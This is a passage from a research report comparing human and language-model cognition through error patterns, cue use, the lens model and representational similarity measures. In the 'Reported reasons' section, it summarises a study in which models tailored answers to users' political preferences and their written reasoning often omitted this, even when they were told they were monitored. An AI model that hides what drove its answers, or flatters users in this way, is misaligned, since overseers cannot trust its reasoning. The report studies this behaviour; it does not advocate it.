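No model can match human data perfectly, because the data are noisy. Researchers estimate a noise ceiling by splitting the participants into two groups and correlating the groups' error rates over items. If the groups correlate at 0.64, a model that predicted the true difficulty of every item exactly would correlate with either group at about 0.8, the square root of 0.64. A model with a correlation of 0.6 has reached three-quarters of that ceiling. Another useful benchmark is how well one person's pattern of errors predicts everyone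 else's, since we can't reasonably expect a model to resemble people more than they resemble one another.

A match can also come from something that makes items hard for almost any learner. People and models both tend to have more trouble with words that are rare or unlikely in context. Researchers therefore include word frequency and predictability in a regression and test whether the model's pattern still helps predict the human one.

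This control is hard to apply to numbers, because frequency fell roughly as a power of size in Cacioli's web counts. If the frequency of n is c·n⁻ᵏ, the log frequencies of a and b differ by k·|ln a − ln b|, which is proportional to their distance on the logarithmic line. A system that compared how common the numerals were would therefore have the same difficulty profile as one that compared their sizes. To separate the two, an experimenter would need numerals whose frequencies depart from the trend, such as round numbers, which are presumably more common than their neighbours.

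### Deleting words from sentences

*Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (Liu, Xiang and Ding, 2024) compared people's and models' choices in a task about sentence structure. A constituent is a group of words that acts as a unit in a sentence. In "John found the cat", both "the cat" and "found the cat" are constituents, but "John found" is not. Participants read about a man who says "she had" instead of "She had an idea", and guessed what he would say for "We put some orders together". The instructions didn't mention deletion or grammar. The answer "We put together" removes the constituent "some orders", while "We put some" removes "orders together", which is not a constituent.

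Thirty native English speakers and thirty native Chinese speakers each completed 24 of these items, and ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) completed 300 runs of 24 items in each language. Both people and ChatGPT removed whole constituents more often than random deletion would. They did so after one demonstration, while a small network that received word meanings and positions, but had no other training on language, needed about 50 demonstrations to reach the same rate.

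People and ChatGPT thus tend to remove the same kind of unit, though not necessarily the same words. A finer comparison used phrases such as "for the future", where a participant could remove the whole phrase or only "the future". Both people and ChatGPT more often removed the whole phrase in English, but only the noun phrase in Chinese. Native Chinese speakers who did the task in English followed the English pattern. This difference between languages is better evidence than the overall rate, because a general habit of removing self-contained chunks would not explain why the choice of chunk depends on the language.

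The match was much weaker in other respects. On sentences with the same structure in both languages, people removed constituents 93 per cent of the time in English and 97 per cent in Chinese. ChatGPT did so 87 per cent of the time in English but only 43 per cent in Chinese. Both of ChatGPT's rates are above chance, so a test against chance would not detect the difference.

The supplement to the published version, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* (2025), also compares people and ChatGPT sentence by sentence. Across 30 sentences, their tendencies to remove only the noun phrase correlated at 0.447 in English and 0.806 in Chinese. Much of the English correlation may come from familiar word pairs. Both people and ChatGPT were more likely to keep the preposition when it formed a common combination with the verb, as in "look at". The strength of that combination correlated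 at 0.439 with people's choices and at 0.556 with ChatGPT's. Holding this strength constant reduces the correlation between people and ChatGPT to about 0.27, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 30 sentences.

When Liu and colleagues gave ChatGPT grammatical nonsense such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval", it still removed constituents more often than chance, but much less often than with meaningful sentences. One of the journal's referees concluded, in the reviews published with *Active Use of Latent Tree-structured Sentence Representation*, that cues from particular words were intertwined with whatever syntactic pattern ChatGPT was using. The referee also noted that ChatGPT's answers varied with the wording of the prompt, while people's were fairly stable. When the prompt attributed the odd sentences to a man who had had a stroke, ChatGPT sometimes added "uh" and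 "um".

Liu and colleagues go further and infer that both people and models represent the sentence as a tree of constituents within constituents. They collected many deletions from the same sentence and looked for the tree that best explained them. The best trees accounted for about 80 per cent of the deleted strings, well above chance. A reader of the linguistics blog Language Log, commenting on its post *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025), objected that recognising single constituents is not the same as representing the whole nested tree. The objection is fair, because a system that only scored how well each string of words holds together could produce deletions that fit a tree without building one.

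Other tests of syntax have found clear mismatches. People link a question word such as "who" to the later point in the sentence where it is interpreted more easily when a clause boundary lies between them than when a noun phrase does. *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models* found no such advantage in the three models it tested.

### When the distance effect reverses

If Leo is taller than Max and Max is taller than Owen, then Leo is taller than Owen. One could work this out by placing the three on a scale and comparing positions, or by going through the statements one at a time. Russin, Kim and colleagues call these the geometric and algebraic strategies in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026). The two strategies should produce opposite patterns of difficulty. Items that are further apart are easier to tell apart on a noisy scale,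 but comparing them step by step takes a longer chain of statements, with more chances to make a mistake.

The team used two tests. In the familiar-items test, participants and models answered questions about items whose order they had already learned, with no useful clues. In the new-items test, they answered questions about unfamiliar items and were shown the comparisons needed to work out the order. A network has to answer the familiar-items test from its weights but can answer the new-items test from its input.

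In the human experiment, 40 adults learned which of seven pictures some aliens preferred, with feedback on 100 trials that compared neighbours in the preference order. On the familiar-items test, accuracy rose with the distance between the pictures. On the new-items test, accuracy fell with distance and response times rose steeply. Response times on familiar items did not depend significantly on distance, so even people did not show that part of the classic distance effect.

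For language models, the familiar items came from five real-world orderings, such as countries by population. The new items were 11 people's names in an arbitrary order of height, and the models saw the ten comparisons between neighbours. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance on familiar items and fell with distance on new ones. People's accuracy reverses too, and this shared reversal is stronger evidence than the ordinary distance effect, because a system that could only compare noisy positions would not show it.

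Even so, the reversal may have different causes in people and models. The models answered the new-items test in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning, so they did not go through the statements as a person can. Russin and colleagues suggest that a model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can complete in one pass. If so, the model fails on long chains because it cannot complete enough steps, whereas a person takes the extra steps but makes mistakes along the way. The parallel is closer when the models reason in writing. In 18 of 19 models, the amount of text needed to approach their best accuracy increased with distance, much as people's response times did.

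People and models also responded similarly when the two strategies conflicted. People who read true statements about animals' weights did better on pairs that were further apart, while those who read statements in a shuffled order did worse on them. When models answered directly, they were more accurate with true statements than with reversed ones in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. Written reasoning usually improved their answers to the reversed statements.

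Russin and colleagues then erased the direction in one model's activations, Qwen3-32B's, that encoded an item's rank. Accuracy on familiar items fell, while accuracy after reasoning did not. Switching off 32 of the model's 4,096 attention heads, chosen because they attended to the relevant statements during reasoning, had the opposite effect. The two profiles thus depend on largely separate mechanisms in this model. The human evidence is less direct. In earlier research, patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex could not work out an order from scrambled statements. This suggests a similar division in people but reveals little about the format of either representation.

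### The course of a decision inside a model

A transformer passes every input through the same number of layers, so it has no obvious counterpart to a person's hesitation over a hard question. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) looked for a counterpart in how the leading answer changes from layer to layer. They applied the logit lens to 18 language models and also tested two vision models.

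Some questions had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois, because it is the state's largest city, though the capital is Springfield. On questions like this, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B typically gave the wrong city a higher probability in its middle layers and the right one a higher probability by the end. GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the wrong city throughout, and Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the right one. Hu and colleagues measured both the size of such a reversal and the "time to decision", the layer from which the correct answer remains more probable.

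Hu and colleagues compared these measures with human data. For capitals, the experimenters recorded each keystroke, including backspaces, as people typed their answers. For questions such as whether a whale is a fish or a mammal, they used existing data on how far people's mouse movements strayed towards the wrong answer. They first predicted the human measures from the model's final probabilities, then added one layer-by-layer measure at a time. Many of the additions improved the prediction, although some combinations of model and measure explained almost nothing.

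This is closer than Centaur's predictions of response times to the timing evidence Pylyshyn wanted, but linking layers to seconds still takes a regression. A common cause outside both systems could also explain part of the result. Chicago probably comes up much more often than Springfield in what both people and models have read, so it may compete with the correct answer in both, even if they retrieve capitals differently. Hu and colleagues conclude only that similar properties of a question may help or hinder people and models.

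### Telling people and machines apart

If two systems represent a task in the same way, it should be hard to tell them apart by how they do it. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to agents that ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's. The team then trained classifiers to tell people from agents, using either their scores or features of how they did each task, such as how often they repeated a choice that had just been rewarded.

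On those 13 tasks, the classifiers that used scores had an average AUC of 0.55. AUC is the probability that a classifier will rate a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With process features, the AUC was 0.88. Three of the four authors work at Proof of Human, a company that presumably has a commercial interest in such differences, but the gap is large. *Just Be Human* (2026) also classifies unknown respondents as people or language models, using their response patterns across tests of cognitive bias.

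Some differences in behavior are stronger evidence about representation than others. In one of the tasks, people and agents selected pictures from a grid equally well but clicked on them in a different order. The agents worked from screenshots and sent their choices to a program that did the clicking, so the order may reflect that arrangement rather than how they represented the pictures. A difference in how people and agents change their choices after a loss is stronger evidence, because it concerns how they use information about the task.

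Rmus and colleagues also trained models to imitate people on three tasks, and measured how often a classifier mistook them for human:

| Model | Taken for human |
|---|---|
| Unmodified frontier agents | 20 per cent or less |
| Centaur | 44 per cent |
| Trained on people's individual choices | 42 per cent |
| Trained on choices and process features | 66 per cent |

The models trained on process features lost most of this advantage outside those features. The classifier labelled them as human 39 per cent of the time on features of the same task that the training had not targeted, and only 20 per cent of the time on a different task. Features the models were not trained on are therefore a better test of a shared representation.

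### Performance under comparable conditions

Linguists distinguish competence (what someone knows about a language) from performance (how they use that knowledge on a particular occasion). A tired person may misread a sentence whose grammar they know. The same distinction matters in comparisons with models, because a model may fail a test for reasons unrelated to its representation of the task.

Experimenters often give people more help than they give models. In Russin and colleagues' first experiment, participants received staged instructions and practice, and had two attempts to get a perfect score on each comprehension check. Of the 65 recruits, the team excluded 11 who failed a check, 13 who did not finish and one whose accuracy was too low. The language models received a short instruction and the question. Researchers normally discard data from a person who misunderstood the task, but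 they may count the same misunderstanding in a model as a difference in cognition.

In the word-deletion experiment, some answers did not remove any words. The referee who questioned the role of syntax also pointed out that a model which leaves the words in may have inferred a different rule from the single example, rather than misunderstood the task. People also removed no words in about 17 per cent of trials in the first experiment; they added words, reordered them or left the sentence as it was. Low scores can also reflect limited access to the input. Rmus and colleagues attribute many of their agents' low scores to tasks with moving images, which the agents saw only as separate snapshots.

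A mismatch is informative only if the model and the people had similar instructions, practice and access to the material. Researchers can add examples to a model's prompt to make up for the practice that people receive. They should choose the examples before seeing whether they bring the model closer to people, because choosing them afterward would be fitting the model to the human data by hand.

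### Why stronger models can fit people worse

If a model makes no errors, there is no error pattern to compare with a human's. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found no distance effect when GPT-3 compared two numbers directly, because the model was so certain of the right answer. GPT-3 did show the effect when it compared the sizes of animals. Today's models are far stronger, so many classic tasks will have the same problem.

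A missing effect does not necessarily mean that the representation has changed. If each position on a logarithmic line has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the line system will be wrong about 22 per cent of the time when comparing 90 with 92, about 16 per cent with 69 and 71, and almost never with 10 and 12. With a quarter of the noise, it will be wrong about once in a thousand attempts on 90 and 92, and even less often on the other pairs. The two versions have the same format and procedure, but an experimenter with a few hundred trials would see a strong effect in the first and probably none in the second.

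Greater knowledge can have a similar effect. People read predictable words faster, and their brains respond less to them (Oh and Linzen, 2026). But a model trained on far more text than anyone could read may assign a high probability to a rare name or technical term that surprises most readers. Reading times predicted from that probability will then be too short. Hu and colleagues relate their results to earlier findings of this kind. In their study, larger models explained more of the variation in human accuracy and response times for syllogisms and for choosing between two possible capitals, but less for sorting animals into categories.

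Researchers can make the task harder, for instance with longer numbers or degraded input, until the model errs about as often as people do. They can also use graded measures, such as the probability of the correct answer or the layer at which it becomes the most probable one, which may still vary when every answer is right. If they instead pick the best-fitting of 20 models, some of its advantage will be luck, so they need to retest it on new items and new people. Any match then supports a claim only about that model, because a larger one from the same family may have a different profile.

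## How can we tell whether people and models rely on the same cues?

A person asked whether 7 or 52 is larger can pick the longer numeral. The number of digits is a cue, a feature of the input that a system can use to reach its answer. This cue works for many pairs of whole numbers, but it doesn't help with 47 and 52, which have the same length. If a person and a model rely on different cues, they do the task differently, even if their answers agree.

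### Matching cues and comparing them

To test whether people and models share a representation, experimenters can match the obvious cues across conditions, so that any remaining effect must have another source. In a number task, they would use numerals of equal length and put the larger number first in half of the trials. Matching only rules out rival explanations, so they can also measure how heavily people and models rely on each cue. Comparing the two patterns can show that the systems are alike.

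In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) tested whether four models can tell from context if the next noun should be animate. They used matched pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the verb, such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which suits an inanimate cause. Both verbs in each pair are single tokens. The researchers averaged each model's preference over at least 400 nouns of each kind, so that no familiar pairing of a verb with a noun could produce the result. The models favoured the right kind of noun after both openings in 45 to 50 per cent of pairs, against 25 per cent by chance. The verbs may still differ in other ways, such as how common they are. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) went further in *Confidence Without Cause*, using computer algebra to prove that the detail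 they varied in physics problems, such as the floor area of a laboratory, had no bearing on the answer.

When experimenters cannot match a cue, they can try to subtract its influence. For example, language models give low probabilities to long sentences and to sentences with rare words, even when these sound perfectly natural. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes a score called SLOR that corrects for both:

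SLOR = (log P(S) − log Pᵤ(S)) / |S|.

P(S) is the probability the model gives sentence S, Pᵤ(S) is the probability expected from its word frequencies alone, and |S| is its length. In 2017, Lappin and colleagues needed scores of this kind to get a reasonable correlation between neural networks' sentence probabilities and people's ratings of how natural the sentences were. The best network reached a correlation of 0.53.

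An effect that survives these controls may still have different sources in people and in models, since nobody can match every cue.

### Brunswik's lens model

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, a framework for comparing cue use, to language models. In the lens model, a judge estimates something that is not directly visible, such as how hard a text will be to read, using only cues such as rare words and long sentences. The cues stand between the world and the judgement like a lens. Each cue has a validity, which is its correlation with the truth, and a degree of use, which is how strongly the judge's answers depend on it.

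Suppose that word rarity and sentence length each correlate at 0.6 with a text's true difficulty, and that they don't correlate with each other. One editor gives word rarity three times the weight of sentence length, and another does the reverse. Both editors' judgements correlate with the true difficulty at

0.6 × (3 + 1) / √(3² + 1²) ≈ 0.76,

so the editors are equally accurate. But their judgements correlate with each other at only (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (3² + 1²) = 0.6.

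The standard analysis of a judge's accuracy would not distinguish these editors either. It uses the lens model equation,

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Here rₐ is the judge's accuracy, Rₑ is how well the cues together predict the truth, and Rₛ is how well they predict the judge's answers. The matching index G is the correlation between those two predictions, and C covers any agreement with the truth that the cues leave unexplained. The editors apply their rules without error, so Rₛ is 1 and the last term disappears. For both editors, Rₑ is about 0.85 and G about 0.89. These figures compare each editor with the truth, so they can match even when the editors depart from the ideal weights by the same amount in opposite directions. To tell whether two judges are alike, we have to compare their weights with each other.

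The weights are harder to estimate when the cues are correlated. Real books with rarer words probably tend to have longer sentences too. If the two cues correlate at 0.8, the editors' judgements become almost the same, even though nothing about the editors has changed.

| | Unrelated cues | Cues that correlate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each editor's correlation with true difficulty | 0.76 | 0.62 |
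| The editors' correlation with each other | 0.60 | 0.95 |

With noisy data, an experimenter could easily conclude from the second set of texts that the editors use the same weights.

### Setting cues against each other

Ordinary sentences make it hard to tell which cues people use to find the agent, the one who performs the action. In "The cow is kicking the pencils", "cow" comes before the verb, agrees with it in number and is the only animate noun. A listener could use any of these cues and get the same answer.

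Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) measured how often word meanings alone are enough to identify the agent in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*. They took verbs with their subjects and objects from real texts, removed the grammatical endings, shuffled the order and asked 484 people which noun was the agent. People chose correctly about 89 per cent of the time in English and 87 per cent in Russian. The team excluded clauses with pronouns, whose form often shows who did what. They conclude that grammatical cues are necessary in at most 10 to 15 per cent of naturally occurring sentences.

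A model could therefore ignore word order and still do well on a test made of ordinary sentences. Mahowald and colleagues point out that this may explain why models that other researchers trained on scrambled text lost only a few percentage points on many language tasks. A model can lose this little on average and still fail completely on the few sentences that depend on word order.

The solution is to build sentences in which the cues disagree. In the four made-up sentences below, each cue predicts a different pattern of agents.

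| Sentence | Word order | Agreement | Animacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cow is kicking the pencils | cow | cow | cow |
| The pencil is kicking the cows | pencil | pencil | cows |
| The cow are kicking the pencils | cow | pencils | cow |
| The pencils is kicking the cow | pencils | cow | cow |

A listener who relies on only one cue will give a different set of answers from one who relies only on another. Most listeners combine cues, and the design can measure that too. The first noun agrees with the verb in the first two sentences but not in the last two, and each pair has one sentence with an animate first noun. The difference between the pairs in how often people choose the first noun therefore reflects agreement rather than animacy.

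MacWhinney, Bates and Kliegl (1984), in *Cue validity and sentence interpretation in English, German, and Italian*, used this method with adult speakers of the three languages. They varied word order, agreement, animacy and stress, and asked which noun was the actor. Americans relied overwhelmingly on word order, choosing the first noun when the verb stood between the nouns and the second when the verb came first or last. Italians relied very heavily on agreement, and Germans on both agreement and animacy. In German and Italian, the effect of stress also depended on word order and agreement, so a single fixed weight for each cue doesn't fully describe how these speakers decide.

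So there is no single human pattern of cue use for a model to match, even in such a basic task. A model that relied on word order in English might resemble English speakers, or it might just favour the first noun in any language. If the same model switched to agreement in Italian, that would be much stronger evidence that it uses cues as people do.

Many conflict sentences are ungrammatical. A listener may take "The cow are kicking" for a slip of the tongue and respond in a way that reveals little about normal comprehension. A model may also handle such text unusually, because its training data will have contained little of it. Grammatical but implausible sentences, such as "The bone chewed the dog" from Mahowald and colleagues, avoid this problem. But in English these set word meaning against all the grammatical cues, so they can't separate the effect of word order from that of agreement.

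### Information that does not reach the answer

Researchers can inspect a model's activations, so Laubrock splits the judge's side of the lens into two stages. The model first turns the cues into internal states (encoding), then turns those states into an answer (readout).

Laubrock tested whether language models can distinguish human-written German texts from AI-written ones. The human texts were students' chat messages, segments of newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters, and the AI texts were counterparts to these. He used six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. He trained probes to predict authorship from the models' activations. He also asked each model who had written the text and compared the probabilities it assigned to the German words for "human" and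 "AI".

He scored probes and answers on the same scale, d′ = √2 · z(AUC), where z converts a probability into the corresponding point on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 is chance performance, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76. A negative d′ means the system tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

| Texts | Probes, median d′ | Answers after post-training, range of d′ |
|---|---|---|
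| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The models' activations separated AI text from human text well, but their answers were mostly near chance or below it. A general reluctance to answer "AI" could not explain the negative scores, because it would affect all texts alike and leave their order unchanged. On the chat messages, most of the post-trained models weighted the cues backwards. Laubrock measured 34 properties of each message and found a matching index between −0.49 and −0.61 for four of the six model families. Several models treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this set had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages.

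In a separate experiment, people judged the chat messages with an AUC of 0.82 (a d′ of about 1.3). The probes' score was close to this, so someone who looked only at the probes might think the models did as well as people. Larger models may do better. In a pilot study, Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked the messages with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, though it labelled few messages as AI-written.

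The probes' success is weak evidence that the models have anything like a concept of AI authorship. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did at least as well on the chat messages, with a d′ of 1.73. Any internal state that preserves a text's words will carry this kind of information.

A training experiment gives better evidence that a model can encode information about authorship without using it in its answers. Laubrock trained one base model, OLMo 2 7B, on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news texts labeled "human" or "AI". With correct labels, the d′ of its answers reached 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, compared with −0.06 and 0.03 when the labels were random. Probes found about as much authorship information as before training. But on the chat messages, correct labels made the answers worse, with a d′ of −0.58. The features that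 mark AI writing in news tend to mark human writing in chats, and the model applied what it had learned from the news. A probe fitted to news texts in the original model predicted the trained model's answers to individual chat messages, with a correlation of 0.68.

Ordinary post-training changed more than readout. Laubrock took two models and, for each, swapped activations between the versions from before and after the first stage of post-training. From about the middle layers onward, only activations at positions after the text carried the change in the authorship answers. In the lower layers of one model, Apertus, activations at the text itself also carried part of the change.

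A model may therefore encode a cue without using it. Laubrock calls such information "represented", but it does not meet this report's definition of representation, which also requires use. Finding agreement or animacy in a model's activations does not show that the model weights these cues as an Italian or a German speaker does. To show that, researchers have to change the cue and see whether the answer changes. They also need to repeat the test after further training, since a modest number of examples can change which cues a model uses.

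### Images that people can ignore

People and models can also differ in how much they use material they could ignore. The text before a sentence affects how natural people judge the sentence to be. Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, discuss a "compression" effect, in which context raises the ratings of bad sentences and lowers those of good ones. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) reports a similar effect in two language models that rated how much sense sentences made. For one, a Llama model, the line relating ratings with and without context was almost identical to the human one.

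The similarity does not hold when the context is an image. Jang, Ilinykh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts*, collected 75 English sentences and made 225 worse versions by translating them into another language and back with an old translation system. People rated the sentences from 1 to 4, either alone or after seeing a relevant or irrelevant image. The images hardly affected the ratings. The originals averaged about 3.54 in all three conditions, while the worse versions averaged 1.96 alone, 2.02 after a relevant image and 1.94 after an irrelevant one.

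Jang and colleagues looked closely at three models, and all three differed from people, though not in the same way. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B showed compression, but InternVL3-8B showed the opposite, which the team could not explain. Lappin, who took part in the study, summarises the results by saying that compression is present in models and more or less absent in people, but this does not fit InternVL3-8B.

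A correlation would have shown little of this. GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with people's when there was no image and 0.87 when there was a relevant one. Ratings can be compressed without changing the order of the sentences. For instance, if every rating moves a fifth of the way towards the midpoint of 2.5, a rating of 1.5 becomes 1.7 and a rating of 3.5 becomes 3.3, but the order stays the same. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) describes a similar pattern in ratings of how easily words call up a mental image. Replacing a blank image with a real one increased every model's error more than people's, even though rank agreement sometimes improved.

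Jang and colleagues suggest that people can set an image aside when they judge a sentence, whereas models process the image along with everything else in the context. Some of their results suggest that readout is part of the explanation. In the small model InternVL3-1B, an irrelevant image reduced the correlation between the model's stated ratings and people's ratings from 0.66 to 0.16, but it reduced the correlation between the model's sentence probabilities and people's ratings only from 0.72 to 0.70. The image seems to have disrupted how this model produced a rating much more than how it processed the sentence. In Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation for sentence probabilities fell more, from 0.70 to 0.57. The mismatch is therefore good evidence that people and these models, all from early 2025 or before, use images differently in this task, but weaker evidence that they represent sentences differently.

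### Reported reasons

Neither people nor models reliably report which cues they used, so we can't just ask them, though that would be much quicker. The best-known evidence about people comes from a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an onlooker might.

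Critics accepted many of the findings but thought the conclusion too sweeping. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that many of the experiments showed each participant only one condition, so participants could not notice what difference the cue made. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they work on a problem, but that their later explanations are less reliable. On this view, a think-aloud transcript is better evidence about cue use than an answer to "Why did you choose that?"

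Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like thinking aloud, but the reasoning often leaves out something that influenced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions along with clues to the user's preferences. In one scenario, about a county's vote on resettling refugees, the clue concerned the user's politics. It appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. The team then checked whether the reasoning mentioned deciding to tailor the answer to the user's preference.

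When their answers matched the preference, all 15 models mentioned deciding to match it less often if the clue came from a tool than if it came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. They also mentioned it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Misunderstanding the clues is unlikely to be the main reason, since the 11 models tested separately identified the preference correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

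A clue that the written reasoning omits may not have influenced the answer, because each preference had only two sides and some answers would have matched it anyway. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model already took a firm position without the clue, but they did not test whether the clue caused each remaining answer. Written reasoning can also misdescribe the procedure, as when a model describes adding two numbers by the school method but computes the sum another way.

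A person and a model giving the same reason for an answer is weak evidence that they used the same cue. Models learn from text in which people explain their choices, so a model can reproduce the usual human explanation regardless of what produced its answer. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the person may be doing something similar. Matching reports would then show only that both can give the usual explanation. A reported reason is still a useful hypothesis, because an experimenter can change the cue it mentions and see whether either answer changes.

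## What do similar internal geometry and good predictions of brain activity show?

Language models and brains have no parts in common, so their internal states are hard to compare. A model may compute 4,096 numbers for each word, while a brain scan may contain about 200,000 measurements, and there is no predefined way to match the measurements to the numbers. Researchers usually handle this by comparing the distances between the model's states with the distances between the brain's states, or by fitting a regression that predicts the brain's states from the model's.

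### Concepts as positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a neural network's concepts are positions in its activation space. This space has one dimension for each unit in the network, so every pattern of activity is a point in it. On this view, called state-space semantics, the closer together two concepts are, the more similar their meanings. Churchland illustrated this with a space of faces, in which faces that look alike are close together.

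Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that closeness is defined only within a single space. Two people could share a concept only if they had the same space, and so the same dimensions. But deciding whether two dimensions mean the same thing is the same problem as deciding whether two concepts do. If two networks have different numbers of units, their dimensions can't even be matched one to one.

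Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions don't matter. They proposed that a point in one space and a point in another represent the same thing if each has the same distances to the other points in its own space. To measure this, they calculated the distance between every pair of points in each network's space, then correlated the two lists of distances. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging one space does not change the correlation, and the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

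Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that learned to label 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. The networks received different input formats, as if they were species with different eyes. Some received light readings as decimals, binary digits or overlapping bumps of activity, while others received only each sample's serial number in a list sorted by colour. Distances between activations in the middle layer correlated at more than 0.87 among networks with the same input format, and at more than 0.8 between networks that used decimals, binary digits and bumps. Correlations with the serial-number networks were somewhat lower. Networks with different numbers of middle units also had similar geometries. Laakso and Cottrell published a longer version of the work in 2000.

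Some of this agreement came from the inputs, since the decimal and bump inputs had nearly identical distances. The binary inputs correlated with each of these at only about 0.6, so the rise to more than 0.8 is more informative. But all the networks learned the same five labels. If two networks each gathered each colour into its own tight cluster and spaced the clusters evenly, their distances would match almost perfectly, even if they distinguished red from purple in very different ways.

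Churchland welcomed the measure as a decisive answer. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused a semantic space, whose dimensions are properties such as hardness or weight, with a neural space, whose dimensions are neurons. Even a perfect method for matching brain states would not show that matching states have the same content. They imagine two people who agree about how hard, black and heavy rocks are. One of them also has a dimension for animacy and thinks rocks are much more animate than turtles. It would be odd to say that the two have similar concepts of a rock.

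The rock example counts against Churchland's suggestion that we can compare a small space with a matching slice of a larger one. It is a weaker objection to Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses all the distances. If rocks lie closer to living things in one person's space than in another's, the measure will detect the difference, as long as the test items include some living things. We can't use it to decide how large a difference is too large, but every method has this problem of grain.

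The complaint about content is stronger, because distances show how a system's states relate to each other, not what they are about. Laakso and Cottrell label each point with the stimulus that produced it, but a stimulus has many properties. The numeral 47 has a numerical size, a pair of digits and a frequency in print, and labeling a state "47" doesn't show which of these it encodes.

### Representational similarity analysis

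Neuroscientists call much the same procedure representational similarity analysis, or RSA. They present the same items to both systems and record the internal state that each item produces. For each system, they put the distances between every pair of states in a table called a dissimilarity matrix. They then correlate the two matrices, usually by rank. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 distances, so 17 numbers give 136. These distances are not independent, because each item contributes to many of them, so researchers test whether a correlation is larger than chance by shuffling the item labels thousands of times and recalculating it each time.

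A small invented example shows how the method can mislead. One system represents how large a number is, on a logarithmic scale. Another represents how often the numeral occurs in text, also on a logarithmic scale, and has no information about size. Suppose that in some collection of texts, 10 occurs 1,600 times, 20 occurs 400 times, 40 occurs 200 times and 80 occurs 50 times. With distances counted in doublings, the matrices contain these values:

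| Pair | Distance in size | Distance in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 and 40 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 and 80 | 3 | 5 |
| 20 and 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 and 80 | 2 | 3 |
| 40 and 80 | 1 | 2 |

The two columns correlate at 0.96, although the systems represent different things. If frequency were an exact power of size, the correlation would be 1. Adding more numbers of the same kind would not help tell the two representations apart, because size and frequency vary together in those numbers.

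The difference between the two systems becomes clear with other numbers. Suppose that 99 occurs 100 times, 100 occurs 10,000 times, 990 occurs 10 times and 1,000 occurs 1,000 times. The size system places 99 very close to 100, while the frequency system places them far apart. The correlation between the two systems is now −0.32.

Marin Dujmović, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues demonstrated both problems in 2022 with image-recognition networks and brain recordings. When features of the test images were correlated, systems that relied on different features could get high RSA scores, which the team called a mimic effect. The scores also changed with the choice of images. An RSA score therefore depends on the test items as well as the two systems, and it supports a claim about the systems only if the items distinguish between the properties that the systems might represent.

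### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, starts from similarities instead of distances. For each system, researchers build a matrix of the similarities between its states for every pair of items, and centre it so that each row and column averages zero. If K and L are the two systems' matrices, then

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

The simplest form of HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) multiplies each entry of one centred matrix by the corresponding entry of the other, adds the products and divides by a constant. CKA is 1 if the two geometries are identical apart from rotation and overall scale. Like RSA, it would give a high score to the size and frequency systems on the first set of numbers.

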